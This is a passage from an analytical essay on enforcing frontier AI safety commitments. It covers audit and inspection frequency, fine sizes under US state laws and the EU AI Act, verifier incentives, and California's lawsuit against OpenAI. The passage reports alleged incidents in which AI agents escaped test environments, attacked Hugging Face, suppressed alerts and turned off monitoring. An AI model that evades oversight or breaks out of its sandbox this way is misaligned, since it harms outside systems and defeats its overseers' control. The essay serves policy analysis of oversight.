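These inspections do not measure how often an inspector would catch a breach that nobody knew about. The Hugging Face investigators started with a known attack and tried to explain it. The weaknesses in the monitoring system prove that its detection rate is below 1, but not how far below. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from that exercise.

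Investigators could estimate part of d from work like this. METR's automated search found the 96 transcripts with falsified records but missed some that the investigators knew about. If investigators read a random sample by hand and found 20 falsified transcripts, 15 of which the search had flagged, they would estimate the search's detection rate at about 75% and the total number of falsified transcripts at about 128. The 75% estimate would be too high if human readers and the search missed the same skillful falsifications.

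Clean reports are weak evidence when d is low. If a developer has a 10% chance of being in breach, a clean inspection with d = 0.8 lowers that to about 2%, but one with d = 0.4 lowers it only to about 6%. A few clean reports would also be weak evidence about the industry as a whole. If four developers were all in breach, four independent inspections with d = 0.5 would all find nothing 6% of the time.

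Voluntary inspections also have no fixed probability, because a developer can narrow the scope of the next one or decline it, for example if it expects to be in breach by then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a review of several developers that METR designed to repeat periodically, but the developers took part by choice and approved what confidential information METR could publish.

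The need for continued access can influence the inspectors too. METR acknowledges that while writing its Hugging Face report, it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its conclusions but says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about whether developers would invite it back.

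## Legal audit duties and fines measured against the gain from a breach

Few laws give an inspector that right. Among the American state laws for frontier developers, only Illinois's requires outside audits, and it does not take effect until 2028. The European Commission can already evaluate a model without an invitation, but no rule requires it to. The maximum fines range from nothing to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the American ones are tiny compared with the $200 million gain in the running example.

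### Who inspects, when and at whose expense

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication and does not require anyone to inspect developers. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes it as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk.

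New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Cooley notes that the act does not require independent audits either.

Illinois's SB 315 copies much of this and adds an audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and to identify any material departures. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report, and must give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

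In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors instead of developers. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer has to hire one. A developer that does may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, an auditor that breaks the law's independence rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

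Newsom soon went further with an executive order that moves the main deadlines from 2028 and 2029 up to 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In the order, he also asks officials and outside experts whether verifiers should work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more direct power over companies that provide general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a Europe-wide risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to act for it and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Act sets no minimum number of evaluations.

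The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Instrument | Outside inspections | Trigger | Who chooses and pays the inspector |
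|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | none required | none | no inspector |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | optional | the developer's request | the developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | none required | none | no inspector |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | yearly from 2028 | the calendar | the developer |
| EU AI Act | no minimum | missing information or a suspected systemic risk | the Commission |
| White House Accord | no enforceable schedule | the company's own promise | the company, in OpenAI's case |

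### How large a gain the fines can deter

The next table applies the deterrence condition to the invented developer, which gains $200 million from a breach. It assumes that courts impose the maximum fine for every violation they count, that an inspection finds either all the violations or none, and that the developer keeps its gain. The last row covers a general California law that matters for the state's suit against OpenAI.

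| Instrument | Maximum fine | Violations needed if discovery is certain | Violations needed if the chance of discovery is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 200 | 1,000 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 68 | 334 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | none for developers | cannot deter | cannot deter |
| SB 315 | no amount in Cooley's summary | – | – |
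| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1, if turnover is at least $6.7 billion | 1, if turnover is at least $33.3 billion |
| White House Accord | none | cannot deter | cannot deter |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 80,000 with one defendant | 400,000 with one defendant |

Under the state laws, the maximum fine depends largely on how many violations a court finds in one breach. Suppose a developer leaves out a promised safeguard for a year but claims in one system card and four quarterly summaries that it is running. A court might count six violations of SB 53, which would cost the developer at most $6 million. A fine of that size would not deter a breach worth more than $6 million, even if discovery were certain. If the court instead counted each day as a violation, the maximum would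 be $365 million, and a 55% chance of paying it would deter a breach worth up to about $200 million. New York City's hiring law counts each day separately, but SB 53 only sets a cap per violation. SB 53 also ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so many fines will probably fall below the cap.

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. At a turnover of $20 billion, it is $600 million, and an inspection probability of one third deters the $200 million breach if inspections always detect it. OpenAI's turnover appears to be higher than that. In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company's annual revenue run rate had passed $40 billion. A full year at that rate would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 billion and lower the minimum inspection probability to one sixth. In September,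 Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a much higher figure, but relied on unnamed sources.

The minimum inspection probability also depends on how much the developer gains from a breach. This table assumes that d = 1; with d = 0.5, every percentage doubles.

| Gain from the breach | Turnover $20 billion | Turnover $40 billion | Turnover $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
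| $50 million | 8.3% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| $200 million | 33.3% | 16.7% | 9.5% |
| $600 million | 100% | 50% | 28.6% |
| $1 billion | cannot deter | 83.3% | 47.6% |

The $40 billion and $70 billion columns probably overstate the fine, because they use current revenue rates, while Article 101 uses turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's revenue has doubled since then, the maximum fine is only 1.5% of its current revenue.

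A larger company may also gain more from a breach. If the gain is 1% of turnover, the minimum inspection probability is one third, whatever the company's size. If the gain is more than 3%, no fine under Article 101 can deter the breach, even if discovery is certain. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, which a developer might well give up to beat a rival to market by a few months.

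### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large test of American enforcement relies on older laws rather than the new fines. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. On its first page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community.

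California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI allegedly told the public that its tests were secure and closely monitored while breaking its own internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these self-reported incidents are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

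Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that is right, an inspector who took the absence of alerts as a sign of compliance could be badly misled.

Much of the complaint concerns the investigation. Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The state says that OpenAI replied mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) gives the alleged stonewalling as much weight as the danger to computer systems.

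OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the company's efforts to understand and fix the problem extensive and transparent, said it had worked constructively with the attorney general, and pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack. Similar failures at other laboratories would be a good reason to investigate those laboratories too, but would not make a misleading statement by OpenAI accurate. Whether OpenAI made such a statement is for the court to decide.

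The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it restore money it obtained unfairly and give up its profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted only the Hugging Face attack, but treated each of the roughly 700 agents as a violation by both, they would total about $3.5 million.

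If the court instead counted each customer who read a misleading safety statement as a violation, the penalties would be $200 million for 40,000 customers and $5 billion for a million. A developer deciding whether to break a commitment therefore has very little idea what F will be.

In late November, Bonta described the case again in his weekly newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. The court had not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

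### Whether other losses make up for small fines

The small size of the fines would matter less if a discovered breach also brought heavier losses. In the running example, the total penalty must be at least $1 billion when the inspection probability is 20%. If the fines come to $6 million, other losses must make up the remaining $994 million.

Court orders are the most direct possibility. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would protect the public from later incidents, but it would deter little by itself, because the developer would only have to start doing what it should have done earlier and would keep whatever it had gained in the meantime. An order that stopped sales would deter much more. If it kept a product with revenue of $4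 billion a year off the market for three months, the developer would lose $1 billion in revenue, though less in profit.

Making developers give up their profits from a breach removes the gain, but only for those that inspectors catch. Even with an additional $6 million in fines, the minimum inspection probability would still be 97%. The profits may also be hard to calculate when the breach happened during internal testing, because the benefit may be a better model a year later.

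Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal under Article 93. If Europe provides a fifth of a developer's $40 billion revenue, a one-month suspension would cost the developer about $667 million in sales, more than half of the maximum fine. The Commission might hesitate because European customers would also lose the service. If developers expected a suspension in only one of every four serious cases, that prospect would add about $167 million to the expected penalty for a detected breach.

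Civil liability works best when a breach has hurt identifiable people. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, for example, seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A developer that skips a safeguard without causing an accident has no victims to compensate, and after a catastrophe it could not compensate all the victims.

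Customers and investors could impose larger losses than any court. A 0.1% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company costs its owners $1 billion. But customers do not seem to have left OpenAI in large numbers after the Hugging Face attack. The report of revenue above $40 billion a year came out in August, a month after the attack, and the less reliable report of nearly $70 billion followed in September. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, so the harm to OpenAI's reputation may still have cost it money, but it would be unwise to assume that customers will impose a $1 billion penalty.

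All these losses may also arrive late. If a developer values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a $1 billion penalty paid after three years of litigation is worth $729 million when the developer decides whether to cheat. The minimum inspection probability then rises from 20% to about 27%.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, objects to the way most new audit schemes choose their auditors. It argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (August 2026) that a verifier has a financial reason to be lenient when the developer selects and pays it. The objection would apply to the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. It also applies to a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where certification by a private verifier would help a company in court without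 fully protecting it. California bans fees that depend on the result, but this addresses only the most blatant form of the problem, since a developer can still choose a different verifier the next year.

Supporters of private verifiers believe governments understand frontier AI too poorly to write good safety rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his proposal into model legislation. According to LawAI, supporters expect private verifiers to know the technology better than any agency, and they expect competition to keep the verifiers' standards up to date.

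Developers clearly need some outside check. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public has no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California bills, as did OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

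When developers choose their own verifiers, whether competition improves audits depends on what those developers want. A developer that has kept its commitments and needs to convince a cautious buyer may pay extra for a strict verifier, while a developer with something to hide wants a lenient one, so competition can reward both kinds.

A small calculation shows when the threat of losing its registration would keep a verifier honest. Suppose it has n clients, all worth the same in future profits. If it reports a breach, that client leaves and n − 1 remain. If it keeps quiet, it keeps all of them unless the state finds out, which happens with probability c. It then loses its registration and every client, so keeping quiet leaves it with n × (1 − c) clients on average. Honesty pays if

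c ≥ 1/n

With ten clients, a 10% chance that the state finds out is enough. With two clients, the chance has to be 50%, and with one, it has to be 100%. A specialized verifier may have only two or three clients because there are so few frontier developers. The threshold would be lower if clients did not always leave after a bad report, for example because a sudden change of verifier would attract an inspection.

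AB 1405 creates the penalty in this calculation but does not ensure that the state will find suppressed breaches. California lets people report auditor misconduct and authorizes officials to investigate it, but few outsiders will know what an auditor left out. Repeating a sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would detect omissions more reliably.

An Illinois agency that expected every developer to comply could not save money by skipping audits, because developers must arrange the audits themselves. This largely solves the commitment problem of the inspection game, at least for the number of audits. The state could keep this benefit without letting developers choose their auditors if it collected the fee from each developer and assigned the auditor itself. Cooley notes that New York and Illinois already charge large developers to help fund the administration of their laws,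 so this change would add only modest administrative work.

LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that misses a dangerous breach may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier mainly risks its reputation. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion and each breach has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that uses up all of it. A breach then costs the insurer $100 million on average, so finding and stopping one is worth that much to it. In the inspection game, the same value of B, the inspector's benefit from catching a breach, gave a breach rate of 2%. With a policy limit of $1 billion, the benefit falls to $10 million and the breach rate rises to 20%. These rates assume that the developer loses its cover, or suffers some other large penalty, when the insurer finds a breach.

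Insurance therefore gives the inspector a better incentive, but only for damage up to the policy limit. With a $10 billion limit, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent the other $90 billion of loss in a $100 billion disaster. It would also have to price coverage for catastrophes that have never happened.

Lawmakers revived SB 813 in a weaker form after LawAI wrote that it had failed for the year, and Newsom signed it in September. The version LawAI described would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system, which leaves more of the deterrent from civil liability in place. A developer that expects to pay $100 million in damages still has a reason to buy a $2 million audit if a good report cuts those damages by 10%, or $10 million.

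A developer may prefer a lenient auditor if the court cannot tell lenient auditors from strict ones. A developer that knows it is in breach may avoid an audit, because the report could become evidence against it. Refusing an audit could in time become a warning sign, but only if most honest developers are audited.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, called California's framework for verifiers premature because the state does not generally require private companies to undergo AI audits. It also warned that a separate California system could conflict with national and international standards. Its first point is partly right, since a register of auditors cannot deter a developer that never hires one. But setting standards for auditors before making audits compulsory seems sensible when so few people are able to carry them out.

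The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations are of little use unless regulations require somebody to act on a worrying result, and that no such regulation exists. This is too sweeping for Europe, where the Commission can restrict a model's sale after an evaluation, but it is a fair criticism of voluntary audits. If a bad result leads to no penalty, F is zero, and audits do not deter breaches, however frequent or accurate they are.

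### What annual audits leave uncovered

Illinois fixes the number of audits in advance, at one a year, as the theory recommends. But a developer that knows the audit date can time a breach to avoid it. Even without such timing, if a brief breach leaves traces for only a month, a yearly audit can find about one in twelve such breaches. The penalty must then be $2.4 billion to deter a breach worth $200 million.

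Year-long records would close this gap. Cooley advises companies to keep consistent records of their tests, risk assessments and incidents, but developers that intend to cheat are the least likely to take that advice. California requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. This rule helps an agency judge the auditor's work later, but it does not preserve logs the auditor never saw.

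The Illinois audit also comes too late to check a developer's claim that a new model needs only light safeguards, because the developer may have released the model months earlier. Testing for "substantial" compliance suits a general review of management, but a developer could pass after skipping one important safeguard.

Illinois handles publication well. The public gets a redacted report, but the attorney general receives the audit report itself, so redactions need not weaken official enforcement.

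### Incident reports as triggers

Incident reports could help inspectors decide where to look between audits, but the laws define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents in California's complaint may fall outside both clauses. In his executive order, Newsom asks whether developers should have to report losses of control more generally. Such a requirement would cover more of the cases that inspectors need to know about.

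A developer may ignore even a clear duty to report an incident if reporting costs more than hiding it. After the Hugging Face attack became public, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Suppose a developer expects a report to bring an investigation and lawsuits that cost $20 million. Hiding the incident is one violation of SB 53, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If that fine were the only consequence of discovery, the developer would save at least $19 million by hiding the incident. If the chance of discovery were 25%, the penalty would have to be at least $80 million for hiding the incident to cost as much as reporting it, on average.

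SB 53 and Illinois's law also protect employees who report dangers, so a developer cannot assume that an incident will stay hidden. But neither law requires the state to send an inspector after a tip-off or an incident report, so a busy agency could file them away without inspecting.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission impose the same maximum fine for refusing access to a model, or for supplying misleading information, as for breaking the underlying rule. A developer therefore cannot reduce its maximum fine by obstructing an evaluation.

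The weakness of the European system is the number of inspections. The Commission decides case by case whether to evaluate a model, much like the inspector in the inspection game. Until it has evaluated some models, developers can only guess at p, the probability of inspection.
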